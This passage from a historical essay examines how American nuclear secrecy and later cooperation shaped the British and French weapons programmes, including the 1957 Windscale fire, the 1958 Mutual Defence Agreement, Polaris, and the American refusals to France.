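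Ministers' statements at the time also point to status as a motive. Attlee kept the main economic ministers out of the January 1947 meeting, where the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". Brown also quotes Bevin as saying "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it". William Penney, who led the design of the bomb, called it the test of a first-class power.

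Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, gives prestige and the memory of 1940 as the two main reasons for Britain's decision to build the bomb. In 1940 Britain had faced Germany without France or the United States, which left its leaders wanting a deterrent of their own. Lanoszka thinks that fear of abandonment only amplified these motives, although he adds that London would have preferred to develop the weapons with Washington. He quotes the conclusion of the official history, which attributes the decision less to calculation than to feelings that Britain needed the bomb to deter an enemy that had one, that a great power must own every major new weapon, and that scientific superiority had to make up for a small population.

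The case that the cut-off drove Britain's programme is stronger if one considers what it signalled. The British government read the McMahon Act as a return to the isolationism that followed the First World War, and feared that it might again have to fight alone. In January 1947 it had no American security guarantee, since the North Atlantic Treaty was still two years away. The refusal to share technology thus coincided with the absence of a promise to defend Britain, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. The guarantee did not end the programme when it came in 1949, but by then Britain had spent years and tens of millions of pounds on its factories.

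Churchill came closest to stopping the British bomb programme. When he returned to office in 1951, he wondered whether Britain needed its own bombs and suggested that it "should have the art rather than the article", meaning the knowledge of how to make them. Cherwell talked him out of it by repeating the objection to dependence he had raised ten years earlier. Churchill's hesitation makes it plausible that generous sharing would have led to a smaller British programme, perhaps merged with the American one. It is much less plausible that Britain would have gone without a bomb altogether.

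### The hydrogen bomb

Britain was still catching up with the United States, which tested a hydrogen bomb a month after Britain's first nuclear test. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its power from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times as destructive as the bombs of 1945. In July 1954, the British cabinet agreed to build one.

This time fear of entrapment seems to have mattered at least as much as fear of abandonment. American bombers had been flying from British bases since 1948 without any clear agreement on when they could use atomic weapons, and Truman had alarmed London by casually mentioning such weapons during the Korean War. A war started by the United States could have led to Soviet bombing of British cities. According to Brown, ministers saw a hydrogen bomb as the only way to restrain the United States while deterring the Soviet Union. A firmer American promise to defend Britain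 could not have removed the concern about restraining the United States.

Ministers also expected the weapon to make the Americans listen to them. The head of the navy, Sir Rhoderick McGrigor, spoke of claiming membership of an "Allied H-Club", and the government hoped that a successful test would restore the wartime partnership. In this respect the McMahon Act did give Britain a motive to build, because a capability of its own might persuade the Americans to share theirs.

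Isolation made the work slower. The British designers started with what their colleagues had learned at Los Alamos by 1946, about a design the Americans later found unworkable. They worked out part of a better one by studying debris from a Soviet test. They also had a deadline, because the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a test ban that could have left Britain permanently behind. Britain held its first Grapple tests in the Pacific in May and June 1957. The hydrogen designs fell short of their designers' goals, and the most powerful explosion, equal to 720,000 tons of TNT, came almost entirely from fission in an unusually large amount of uranium. In October, one of the reactors supplying the programme caught fire. Britain successfully tested a true hydrogen bomb in November.

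### The reactors at Windscale

Each Windscale reactor, or "pile", was a stack of about 2,000 tons of graphite with 3,440 horizontal channels running through it. Graphite slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium atoms and keeps the reaction going. Workers pushed uranium rods, sealed in aluminium cans, into the front of each channel. Inside the pile, some of the uranium turned into plutonium. The workers then pushed the cans out of the back into water and sent them to a chemical plant.

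Fans blew air through the channels to cool the fuel, and the hot air went up a chimney about 400 feet high. Radioactive material from a burst can could therefore go straight into the open air, and the cooling air would feed any fire.

The large American plutonium reactors, at Hanford in Washington State, were cooled with water instead. Losing the water could make such a reactor run out of control, so the Americans kept theirs at least 50 miles from any town of more than 50,000 people. Similar rules would have ruled out all of England and Wales. *The story of the Windscale Piles* (Hampshire, 2022) explains that the government chose air cooling because it lacked land for a safety zone. Hinton also expected air cooling to cut the cost by 40 per cent and save time. The choice was partly a safety measure, but it replaced the risk of a runaway reaction with a greater risk from fire.

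The graphite posed another problem. Neutrons knock its carbon atoms out of position, and the displaced atoms store energy. This is called Wigner energy, after the physicist Eugene Wigner, who discovered the effect during the Manhattan Project. If the graphite warms up enough, the atoms fall back into place and release the energy as heat. That heat can set off further releases nearby, so the temperature may rise suddenly even when the reactor is off.

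### What the British knew

British scientists knew about the Wigner effect when they designed the piles, but they had little data on it because the Americans had excluded them from US work on graphite. After Chadwick, the only Briton to see Hanford was Lord Portal, the head of the British programme, who was not a scientist and brought back little useful information.

Britain still received some American help. In 1948 Walter Zinn, who ran an American nuclear laboratory, visited and explained which way irradiated graphite expands. Hinton's engineers redid their calculations and found that their design, which they were already building, would not work. They had to rearrange the graphite blocks to leave room for the expansion. With a full exchange of information, they would probably have caught this serious mistake sooner and might have caught others.

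The British also knew about the danger of fire. Edward Teller, another leading American physicist, warned them in 1948 that a release of Wigner energy might ignite the fuel. William Marley, a British physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, gave a similar warning about a fire in a control rod. Their colleagues considered the risk slight compared with the dangers of water cooling.

Information from America also led, by accident, to the piles' best safety feature, the filters on their chimneys. Terence Price, a young British scientist, worried that a fire would blow radioactive dust up the unfiltered chimneys. Nuclear Engineering International recounts that the chairman of the design committee told him not to be "so silly". John Cockcroft, who headed the research laboratory at Harwell, then visited the American reactor at Oak Ridge, learned of uranium dust in the area, and ordered filters. The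 builders had already started the chimneys, so they had to put the filters at the top. Engineers mocked the filters as Cockcroft's follies. The dust at Oak Ridge turned out to have come from a chemical plant, not the reactor.

### Five years of warnings

By 1952 the British no longer needed the Americans to tell them about the problem. In May the temperature of Pile No. 2 rose mysteriously while it was shut down, and in September the same thing happened in Pile No. 1, this time with smoke. Investigators found that the smoke came from lubricating oil and the heat from Wigner energy. Closing the piles would have delayed the weapons programme by up to four years, so the operators looked for a way to keep them running.

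They periodically switched off the fans and ran the pile at low power to warm the graphite and release its energy gradually, a process they called annealing. It worked at first, but some pockets of graphite kept their energy, and later attempts needed higher temperatures. Even so, managers allowed longer gaps between annealings, from 20,000 megawatt-hours of operation to 30,000 and then 40,000. The assistant manager asked for enough thermometers to measure temperatures throughout the core. He got 66 for the graphite and 20 for the fuel, in a pile with more than 70,000 fuel cans. Scientists from Harwell attended the first two or three annealings and then left the work to the operators.

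The hydrogen bomb added to the strain. It required tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and there was no time to build a new reactor to make it, so the operators put cans of a lithium-magnesium alloy into the piles, where neutrons turned some of the lithium into tritium. To get more tritium from each can, engineers widened the alloy rods in stages from half an inch to an inch, and by December 1956 they had removed a layer of lead and an outer can. The alloy burned easily. It also absorbed neutrons, so the piles needed slightly enriched uranium to keep running. Some later accounts say that staff warned about these changes and that managers overruled them.

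### The fire

On 7 October 1957 the operators began annealing Pile No. 1 again. By the next morning most of their instruments showed the graphite cooling, which suggested that the energy release had stopped too early, so they heated the pile again. On 10 October one channel was still getting hotter. They let in air to cool it and detected radioactivity in the chimney. They then removed a plug to look inside and saw that the metal was glowing.

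The fire spread to about 120 channels. Men tried to push out the burning fuel with steel rods and scaffolding poles, but many of the cans had jammed. Carbon dioxide had no effect. On the morning of 11 October they used water, knowing that it might cause a hydrogen explosion. The fire died down only after Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, also shut off the air.

The fire spread radioactive material across Britain and parts of Europe. Filters caught some of it, but the authorities still had to destroy milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland because of radioactive iodine, which can cause thyroid cancer. One estimate attributes about 100 long-term cancer deaths to the accident. A 2024 study found no increase in thyroid cancer among people who had been young children in the area, possibly because they did not drink the milk.

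Penney's committee of inquiry concluded that the operators had applied the second heating too soon and too quickly, and that this had most likely burst a can of uranium, which then caught fire. It could not rule out that the fire had started in a lithium-magnesium can instead. The official historian Lorna Arnold, who studied the accident decades later, thought the exact cause remained uncertain. She did not blame the operators, because she thought an accident had become inevitable.

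### Isolation or haste?

Isolation mattered most at the design stage. British engineers had to scale up from small experimental reactors with little data on how graphite would age. A full exchange with the Americans would have given them more data and might have helped them plan the annealings. But the Hanford reactors were water-cooled, so their records would have been an imperfect guide to an air-cooled pile. American practice was not especially reassuring either. Groves told the British in 1946 that he would not be surprised to get a call any morning saying that one of his own reactors had "gone up".

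After 1952, haste and poor management explain much more. Windscale's managers knew that the graphite could heat up by itself, but kept the piles running because the weapons programme needed plutonium and then tritium. They lengthened the intervals between annealings without enough instruments to see what was happening. They could also have given the operators longer written instructions without any American secrets. Nuclear Engineering International cites David Mosey, a safety specialist who reviewed the accident, as saying that the operators' written guidance for annealing was a memo of less than a hundred words.

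The cut-off contributed indirectly to the haste. Britain had to make its own tritium in ageing reactors because it had no access to American tritium, and it wanted a hydrogen bomb quickly, in part to win back American cooperation. But the testing deadline and the desire for great-power status would have created pressure anyway.

The accident also counts against the guess by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe that Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed when catching up with an American weapon. Britain took serious risks to keep its rank and to finish testing before a ban, even though it did not regard the United States as an enemy and coming second would not have been a disaster for it.

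### Why Macmillan withheld the report

Penney's committee quickly produced *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, drawing on 73 technical exhibits and interviews with 37 people. Penney submitted it on 26 October 1957, at a delicate moment for the prime minister, Harold Macmillan. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, three weeks earlier, and the shock had made President Eisenhower much keener on working with allies. He had just promised Macmillan closer nuclear collaboration, but Congress still had to change the law.

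Times Higher Education's *No stranger to fall-out* reports Arnold's view that Macmillan feared the fire would help Americans who opposed cooperation argue their case. Sun quotes Macmillan's worry that publishing the report "might put in jeopardy our chance" of getting Congress to agree. Sun also writes that the report revealed that material for a hydrogen bomb had fuelled the fire. That overstates the finding, because the committee treated the lithium-magnesium cans as the less likely cause. Macmillan also wanted secrecy because he thought the report's criticism of the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, would shake the British public's confidence in nuclear power.

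The authority wanted to publish the whole report, but Macmillan recalled the copies and in November issued a shorter account, which summarised the technical findings fairly well but partly blamed the operators' judgement. He kept the full version even from Hinton, who had built the piles and by then ran the national electricity industry, including its new nuclear power stations. The British government released Penney's full report in January 1988. The fire led to reforms, including an independent nuclear inspectorate. In June 1958, Congress amended the law to allow a new agreement with Britain.

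## Britain after 1958: cooperation restored

President Eisenhower signed the amended law on 2 July 1958, and the next day the two governments signed a treaty usually called the Mutual Defence Agreement. It reopened the exchange of weapon designs that the McMahon Act had stopped twelve years earlier. Over the next decade Britain abandoned its own long-range missile and its first line of hydrogen bombs, and relied on American technology instead. Britain still made its own warheads and decided for itself whether to use them.

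### Why Washington changed course

Eisenhower had wanted to share more with Britain since he took office in 1953. He called the McMahon Act a "terrible piece of legislation", but only Congress could change it, and its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy guarded nuclear secrets closely. An amendment in 1954 let American officers tell allies how to use nuclear weapons, but not how to design them. In 1956 Eisenhower offered Britain technology for submarine reactors. The committee questioned whether the law allowed this and whether British security was good enough, and he withdrew the offer.

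Two events in the autumn of 1957 changed minds in Congress. After Sputnik, the Soviet Union seemed to have overtaken the United States in some fields, so pooling resources with allies became attractive. The Americans also wanted bases in Britain for their new Thor missiles, which could not reach the Soviet Union from the United States. Britain's successful hydrogen bomb test in November weakened the old objection about spies in Britain, because there was less point in withholding secrets from a country that had worked out many of them for itself.

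Sputnik explains the timing of Congress's decision better than its choice of Britain. In December 1957 Eisenhower asked for more freedom to cooperate with all the NATO allies, and the Soviet lead in space was as good a reason to help Italy as to help Britain. Congress gave him much less, reserving the most sensitive help for allies that had already made their own nuclear weapons, and only Britain had.

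### The "substantial progress" condition

The rule is still in force, in the U.S. Code's section on international cooperation. The president may share some information with any ally that contributes substantially to mutual defence, including what the ally needs to plan for nuclear war, train its forces and build aircraft or missiles that can carry American weapons. To receive information that would improve its own weapons, an ally must have made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". A companion clause applies the same test to transfers of nuclear material for weapons and of the non-nuclear parts of a bomb.

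The Joint Committee's 1958 report required an ally to be able to make a variety of weapons on its own, with laboratories, factories, a test site and trained staff. An ally that had only carried out a few test explosions would not qualify.

Supporters of the condition wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and they reasoned that helping a country that already had the bomb would not add to the number of countries that had it. The Federation of American Scientists (1958), which campaigned on nuclear policy, had warned that the original bill might put weapons in the hands of more and more countries, but it was willing to accept help for Britain as a special case. Senator Clinton Anderson, who shared its concern, extended the condition to non-nuclear parts so that no ally could receive what he called a do-it-yourself bomb kit.

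That reasoning holds for the day the law passed. Over a longer period, the condition gave other allies a reason to build their own weapons, because they could get American help with them only after doing most of the work themselves. An ally that held back could expect only training and access to American weapons under American guard.

French officials understood the condition this way. NATO's secretary-general, Paul-Henri Spaak, had thought Washington was ready to treat France like Britain, but the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1959) called this "entirely incorrect". France tested its first two bombs early in 1960. That April, French atomic energy officials asked John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, how the tests affected France's eligibility. According to the State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in France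 to the Department of State* (1960), McCone replied that under the law and the committee's report, the US could not conclude that France had made enough progress. He also saw no advantage for France in having an American mission examine what it had achieved.

In September 1961, after two more French tests, the president sent Congress an agreement with France. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy noted that it resembled earlier ones with West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey, Greece and Italy, none of which had nuclear weapons. Building a bomb had therefore gained France little under American law. The condition rewarded an ally only once its programme was mature, when it had already spent most of the money and was least likely to give up.

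### What each side gave

The treaty, which Her Majesty's Stationery Office published as *Agreement for Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence* (1958), covers several kinds of exchange:

- Military information: war plans, training, assessments of enemy weapons, and the design of missiles and aircraft to carry nuclear weapons.
- Weapon designs: either country may give the other secret information if it decides, after consultation, that the other needs it to improve its own weapons.
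- Submarine propulsion: the United States agreed to sell Britain one complete nuclear power plant for a submarine, with ten years' supply of fuel.

The treaty forbids either side from transferring complete nuclear weapons. A 1959 amendment allowed Britain to receive non-nuclear parts and weapons material. Neither country may pass on what it receives to a third country without the other's permission, so the United States gained some control over whom Britain could help. The CIA observed in a 1974 assessment that Britain could not legitimately share much of its sensitive nuclear and missile technology without American consent.

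The treaty was a firmer commitment than Roosevelt's secret wartime promises, because Congress had considered it. The treaty as a whole could end only by mutual consent, but either government could stop the exchange of information after ten years, or at five-year intervals after that, by giving a year's notice. Each could also refuse any transfer it thought too risky. In November 2024 they extended the treaty indefinitely.

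American and British weapons designers met in Washington in August 1958. The Americans described nine of their weapons and the British seven, including devices that Britain was about to test in the Pacific. Macmillan wrote in his diary that the Americans had "thought interchange of information would be all give". The Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that some British advances would benefit the United States. John Corner, a British weapons scientist, estimated that his side gained two years of knowledge from the first meetings.

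Between 1960 and 1979 Britain also sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received 6.7 kilograms of tritium and 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in exchange. Much of the uranium fuelled submarines. With the American tritium, Britain no longer depended entirely on its own reactors for the material, which eased one of the pressures behind the Windscale fire.

The most important thing Britain took was the American W28 warhead, which was lighter than Green Grass, the warhead in Britain's first high-yield bombs, and used much less nuclear material. British engineers adapted it to their own manufacturing methods and called the result Red Snow. A Yellow Sun bomb cost about £500,000 with a Red Snow warhead, against £1.2 million with Green Grass. BASIC's *A History of the United Kingdom's WE 177 Nuclear Weapons Programme* (2019) gives Red Snow's yield as one megaton, equal to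 a million tons of TNT. Britain made these warheads itself, so it controlled them from the start.

### Project E: American bombs under American guard

Britain had already tried a more limited kind of access. In the mid-1950s it was building bombers faster than bombs, and Churchill asked Eisenhower to supply the missing bombs. Under Project E, which the two governments agreed in 1957, the United States stored bombs at British air bases for British aircraft to carry. American personnel guarded and maintained them, and only the American president could release them. The same arrangement covered the warheads of 60 Thor missiles that the Royal Air Force operated from 1959 to 1963.

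The scheme gave Britain a much larger striking force at little cost, but American custody of the bombs caused practical problems. Handing over the bombs added about ten minutes to the time the bombers needed to get ready. The air force also wanted to scatter its bombers across many airfields in a crisis, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them together. It could not do this with the American bombs, because their guards had to stay with them. Above all, about half of Britain's nuclear force could not attack without a decision in Washington.

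The air force stopped using Project E bombs for its main strategic force in 1962, as soon as it had enough powerful British ones. Britain kept American weapons longer for aircraft and army units assigned to NATO, where a war would have involved the United States anyway, and the last of them left in 1992. The government accepted American control over weapons it would use alongside the Americans, but wanted weapons it could fire itself for a war in which Britain might be alone. The American bombs also helped Britain act separately, because they freed British ones for bases in Cyprus and Singapore.

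An earlier American offer had failed for the same reason. In 1949 the United States proposed to set aside some of its bombs for Britain, most of them to be kept in North America, if Britain cut back its own programme. Britain would have had nuclear weapons well before its own first test, but the chiefs of staff replied that depending on others for such a weapon was not "compatible with our status as a first class power". They offered to limit the British programme in return for bombs. Negotiations collapsed after Fuchs's arrest in 1950. The dispute suggests that Britain would have given up part of its programme for weapons it controlled, but not for a promise of access.

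### Blue Streak, Skybolt and Polaris

Blue Streak was to be Britain's own long-range ballistic missile. Its engines and structure drew on American designs, but Britain would have built and controlled it. Its main weakness was that crews had to fuel it at a fixed site shortly before launch, so a Soviet attack might have destroyed it on the ground. Completing it would also have cost hundreds of millions of pounds.

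In March 1960 Eisenhower offered Macmillan a cheaper alternative, Skybolt, an American missile that a bomber could launch about a thousand miles from its target. The United States would pay to develop it, and Britain would buy the finished missiles and fit its own warheads. At about the same time Macmillan agreed to let American missile submarines use Holy Loch in Scotland. His government cancelled Blue Streak as a weapon in April.

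This was the clearest case of sharing leading Britain to stop building a weapon, and it left Britain with no long-range missile of its own if Skybolt failed. Eisenhower had offered Skybolt only if its development succeeded, but the British government relied on it as though it were certain to arrive.

Skybolt's first five test flights failed. By late 1962 Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, had concluded that other American missiles would do the job better for less money, and the administration decided to cancel it. The United States was losing one weapon among several, but Britain's bombers would have nothing to replace their short-range missiles as Soviet air defences improved. Many in London also suspected a political motive, because McNamara had publicly criticised small independent nuclear forces that summer, and some American officials hoped that Britain would give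 up its own.

Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau in December 1962. Kennedy offered to share the cost of continuing with the Skybolt missile, but Macmillan did not want to pay for a weapon that the Americans had publicly dismissed. He asked instead for Polaris, a missile that submarines could launch from underwater, where they were very hard to find. Kennedy's advisers worried that favouring Britain would upset other allies, and the two leaders agreed to make a similar offer to France. But Kennedy had reason to fear that refusing Macmillan would bring down a friendly government or turn it against the United States.

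They agreed that Britain would buy the missiles, build the submarines and supply the warheads. It would assign the force to NATO, except when the British government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. The two countries signed the Polaris Sales Agreement on 6 April 1963, and the first British Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968.

The cancellation of Skybolt tests the prediction that an ally will most want its own capability after a supplier withdraws one it has promised. It made British ministers more anxious about independence, but they used the crisis to get Polaris, a better American missile, on firmer terms rather than revive Blue Streak. Blue Streak was vulnerable and expensive, and restarting it made little sense when Polaris was available. Britain could press for Polaris because the Americans valued its bases and support. An ally with less to offer might have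 been left with nothing. Britain did speed up one weapon of its own, a version of the WE 177 bomb, to keep its bombers useful until the Polaris submarines were ready.

### Violet Club and its replacement

Britain's first high-yield bomb, Violet Club, was a hurried stopgap. The chiefs of staff wanted a weapon in the megaton range as soon as possible, so designers put a Green Grass warhead into a casing with the same flight characteristics as an existing bomb's. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, puts the bomb's estimated yield at half a megaton and dates its deployment to early 1958, with only five planned. Britain had never tested the warhead, and its designers had predicted the yield from related devices.

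Green Grass contained more uranium than was needed to sustain a chain reaction. The uranium formed a hollow shell, which kept it from reacting until explosives crushed it inwards. An accident that crushed the shell could have caused a nuclear explosion. The designers filled the hollow with steel balls to keep the shell from collapsing, but the ground crew had to remove them before take-off, and nobody could put them back in flight.

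LABRATS, a group that campaigns for nuclear test veterans, describes the steel balls as a hasty measure that left the bomb unsafe in several situations that worried the air force, including an aircraft fire after the crew had removed the balls. Neither LABRATS nor the Nuclear Weapon Archive is an official historical source, and some of the more colourful stories about Violet Club deserve caution. But the basic danger follows from the amount of uranium and the need to remove the balls before flight.

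The air force later moved the Green Grass warheads into a better casing to make Yellow Sun Mark 1, but the warheads themselves were still dangerous. Red Snow replaced them from 1961 in Yellow Sun Mark 2. Red Snow needed much less nuclear material and no steel balls, and it came from a design the Americans had tested.

Two later accidents gave some evidence of how the American design behaved in a crash. American bombers carrying Mark 28 bombs, which used the W28 warhead, crashed near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. The conventional explosives went off in two of the four bombs at Palomares and in all four at Thule, scattering plutonium but causing no nuclear explosion. A Violet Club without its steel balls might have done far worse in a similar crash. Red Snow was not identical to the American bombs, so the comparison is approximate.

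Britain could probably have developed a safer warhead without American help. In August and September 1958 it tested several of its own more advanced devices, which could have led to a replacement for Green Grass. But Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union then stopped testing for almost three years. Without an American design, Britain might have had to keep Green Grass for longer, put another untested warhead into service or break the pause. American help gave Britain a safer weapon sooner and removed the main reason to rush the next one.

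### A smaller programme that lasted

By 1970 Britain depended on the United States for much of its nuclear force, but not for all of it.

| | Before the 1958 agreement | By 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | British designs | Made in Britain with the help of American designs |
| Long-range missile | Blue Streak, in development | Polaris, bought from the United States |
| Nuclear submarines | None in service | Built in Britain, at first with an American reactor and later with British ones |
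| Weapons tests | Australia and the Pacific | Nevada, from 1962 |
| Decision to fire | British for British weapons, joint for Project E | British for the Polaris force |

The agreement clearly narrowed the British programme. It is harder to say whether the programme would have survived without it. Brown's evidence on ministers' motives in the 1940s and 1950s suggests that they would have gone to great lengths to keep a bomb. But Blue Streak had become unaffordable before Britain had anything to replace it, and a British submarine missile would have cost even more. Without sharing, Britain would most likely have been left with ageing bombers carrying British warheads, a force that a later government might have given up. American help probably kept Britain a nuclear power but made it less of an independent developer.

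Sharing also left Britain able to do difficult work itself. In the 1970s it developed Chevaline, an upgrade to help Polaris warheads get past the missile defences around Moscow, at a cost of about £1 billion. BASIC's history of the WE 177 describes the engineering support and trials that Britain needed just to keep one type of bomb in service. Britain would not have kept those skills if it had only bought finished weapons.

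Britain controlled the firing of its missiles but still depended on American decisions in other ways. If the United States stopped providing parts and technical support, the British force could still operate for a time, but it would become steadily harder to maintain. When Britain replaced Polaris with the American Trident missile, its National Audit Office found that most of the money for developing and producing the warhead had been spent in the United States. Britain's nuclear tests in Nevada ended in 1992 because the United States suspended testing there, and Britain has not tested a weapon since.

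## France: refused help and built its own deterrent

France wanted a bomb for many of the same reasons as Britain, but the United States refused it most help with nuclear weapons until the early 1970s. France still had nuclear bombers by 1964 and a missile submarine on patrol by 1972, armed with weapons it had designed itself.

### The decisions before de Gaulle

The governments of France's Fourth Republic, an unstable parliamentary system, made most of the early decisions about the country's nuclear programme. People often credit Charles de Gaulle, who replaced that system and led France from 1958 to 1969, with starting the programme. In 1952 parliament approved reactors at Marcoule, in southern France, that could make plutonium for weapons. According to Lanoszka, official working groups on the weapons themselves first appeared at the end of 1954, when Pierre Mendès France was prime minister.

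A March 1964 overview, summarised in NonPro Archive's *French Nuclear Weapons Program* (2023), links France's turn towards nuclear weapons to the discovery of large uranium deposits. If that is right, France acted partly because it could now mine its own uranium, whereas Britain had to bargain with the United States over ore from the Congo.

The programme then sped up. In November 1956 the defence ministry and the French Atomic Energy Commission agreed to prepare a test. The government set up a test centre in the Sahara in 1957, and in April 1958 Prime Minister Félix Gaillard ordered the first explosion for early 1960. De Gaulle returned to power two months later and kept to that timetable. He also cancelled a joint weapons project with Italy and West Germany, because he wanted France to build weapons only for itself. On 13 February 1960 France exploded a bomb of about 70 kilotons in the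 Algerian desert, more than four times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

American secrecy had been in force since 1946, so it does not explain why France acted in 1954. Not everyone in Paris saw the programme as defiance. Lanoszka writes that in 1957 some officials still wanted American help with it and expected to get it. The "substantial progress" condition for American help became law three months after Gaillard's order.

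### Why France doubted the American guarantee

France had an American security guarantee from 1949, when it joined NATO. But in the early 1950s President Eisenhower adopted a strategy called the New Look, which relied on nuclear weapons to make up for smaller armies. French commanders concluded that nobody could defend Western Europe without them. Lanoszka quotes the head of the armed forces predicting that only countries with their own nuclear weapons would keep "some degree of autonomy in defense" and have a real say in the alliance's plans.

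The guarantee also became more dangerous for the United States to honour. When NATO began, the Soviet Union could hardly reach American cities, but by the late 1950s it was building missiles that could. In 1959 de Gaulle asked Eisenhower whether future presidents would "take the risk of devastating American cities" to keep Berlin, Brussels and Paris free.

This was fear of abandonment, and it had some basis. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first if it could not stop a Soviet invasion by other means. Yet Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, later wrote that he had privately urged Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use them first. In 1979 Henry Kissinger, by then out of office, told a private meeting in Brussels that the allies should stop asking for assurances that Americans could not possibly mean. HCSS (2020), a Dutch research institute, cites both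 in a review of Lanoszka's book.

French strategists reasoned that their force could be smaller than the Soviet one as long as it threatened more damage than conquering France was worth to Moscow. Carrying out the threat might mean the end of France, but a country's threat to retaliate for the destruction of its own cities is easier to believe than a threat to sacrifice those cities for another country's.

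Better American promises could have done little to ease this doubt, because it concerned what a president would do in a crisis. Lanoszka argues that American troops stationed nearby reassure allies more than words do. But France built a bomb even though the United States had hundreds of thousands of soldiers in Europe.

### Indochina, Suez and the fear of American wars

France's colonial wars added to its doubts. In spring 1954, Vietnamese communist forces besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and France asked for American air strikes. Eisenhower declined. According to Lanoszka, French leaders were disappointed that the New Look's threatening language had not led to a nuclear response. The North Atlantic Treaty did not extend to Indochina, so the refusal would count as abandonment only under Snyder's broader definition. France's first weapons working groups appeared later that year.

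The Suez crisis of 1956 was worse. Britain and France, in league with Israel, attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. The Soviet premier hinted at rocket attacks on London and Paris. The United States put pressure on the pound until Britain stopped fighting, and France could not continue alone. The lack of American support against a Soviet threat fits fear of abandonment as a motive for building a French bomb. The financial pressure was closer to coercion, and a French bomb would not have prevented it.

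The Suez crisis strengthened French politicians and officers who already wanted a bomb, and the agreement to prepare a test followed within weeks. But Suez alone cannot explain the French programme, since Britain went through the same humiliation and Macmillan responded by working to restore relations with Washington.

France also wanted status, a motive distinct from fear of abandonment or entrapment. In the early 1950s it considered joining a European Defence Community whose members would have given up military atomic programmes. De Gaulle, then out of office, objected that this would make France permanently dependent. One French diplomat argued that an army without atomic weapons would "no longer be an army". In September 1958 de Gaulle proposed that France join the United States and Britain in directing Western strategy worldwide, including decisions on using nuclear weapons. Eisenhower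 would not agree to a formal arrangement of this kind.

That proposal also reflected fear of entrapment. De Gaulle made it during a crisis over islands held by Taiwan, when the United States might have gone to war with China without consulting France. In 1966 he withdrew French forces from NATO's integrated command, arguing that America's conflicts elsewhere could spread to Europe and draw France in automatically. Fear of entrapment explains this withdrawal better than it explains the bomb, because France could have kept out of American wars without nuclear weapons, though having them made it safer to distance itself from the United States.

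### American refusals and the Polaris offer

The United States withheld its most secret technology from France but sold it some of the equipment that made the French nuclear force useful. It refused to share warhead designs, and in 1958 and 1959 it also refused to transfer an inertial guidance system, which steers a missile without outside signals (Mounier-Kuhn 2013, *Les supercalculateurs*). But in 1959 it agreed to supply enriched uranium for a land-based prototype of a submarine reactor. It also sold France twelve tanker aircraft that could refuel Mirage IV bombers in flight. Without the tankers, the bombers could not have reached many Soviet targets and returned.

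In December 1962, after agreeing at Nassau to sell Polaris missiles to Britain, Kennedy offered them to France on similar terms. De Gaulle rejected the offer at a press conference on 14 January 1963. He pointed out that France had neither the submarines to launch the missiles nor the hydrogen warheads to arm them. Like Britain, France would have had to assign the force to NATO except in an emergency. De Gaulle doubted that France could pull its submarines out of a joint command during a nuclear crisis.

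The same terms were worth less to France than to Britain, because Britain had American help with its warheads. Kennedy's officials hinted that they might discuss more, but de Gaulle did not pursue it. That summer Kennedy suggested that the United States might help France do without atmospheric tests if France signed a treaty banning them, and de Gaulle refused again. By then, France lacked American help both because the United States had refused to give it and because de Gaulle rejected the conditions attached.

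On 20 April 1964 the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) made the written policy stricter. It ordered controls on any assistance likely to affect the "timing, quality or costs" of French nuclear warheads or strategic missiles. The controls covered private companies and sales through third countries as well as government exchanges. The memorandum exempted national forces assigned to NATO on the terms agreed at Nassau, so Britain could go on receiving help.

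American officials also feared that the mere existence of a French force would create irresistible pressure for a West German one, according to Badalassi and Gloriant's *France, Germany, and Nuclear Deterrence*. Some feared that a French strike on the Soviet Union could draw the United States into a nuclear war it had not chosen.

Existing agreements gave France some protection from American refusals. In late 1964 the United States was considering a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235 under the 1959 agreement. Rusk urged approval in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*. He thought refusal would cause the French only minor technical inconvenience but would look like breaking a firm commitment. He saw no comparable political objection to blocking computer sales, because no agreement between governments covered them.

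Access to weapons under American guard was easier to withdraw. In the early 1960s the United States supplied nuclear warheads for French forces in West Germany but kept control of them, as it did under Project E in Britain. It took them back when France left NATO's integrated command in 1966. Although France had caused this break itself, it still chose to replace the lost weapons with a short-range nuclear missile of its own, Pluton, which entered service in 1974.

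### The supercomputer and the Plan Calcul

Hydrogen bomb designers needed very fast computers to calculate how a weapon would behave in the instant before it blew apart. The French Atomic Energy Commission wanted a CDC 6600, then the fastest computer in the world, from the American company Control Data. In May 1965 the US government refused an export licence. A compromise in October 1966 let the commission's civilian side import such machines but still barred its weapons division. The civilian side received a CDC 6600 a year later and a large IBM computer in 1968.

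In 1966 the French government also launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a national computer industry, and backed a new company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), with public money and orders. The refusal certainly gave the plan's supporters a good argument, and the timing suggests that it prompted the plan, but there had already been alarm in 1964, when the American company General Electric took over Bull, France's leading computer maker. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, places the plan within de Gaulle's wider effort to reduce dependence on the United States.

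The machines CII planned to build also suggest that the plan was not simply a reply to the embargo. According to Mounier-Kuhn, the plan's main goal was a range of medium-sized business computers. Plans for a very large machine, the P4, remained vague, so the plan would have done little for weapons designers waiting for a substitute for the CDC 6600.

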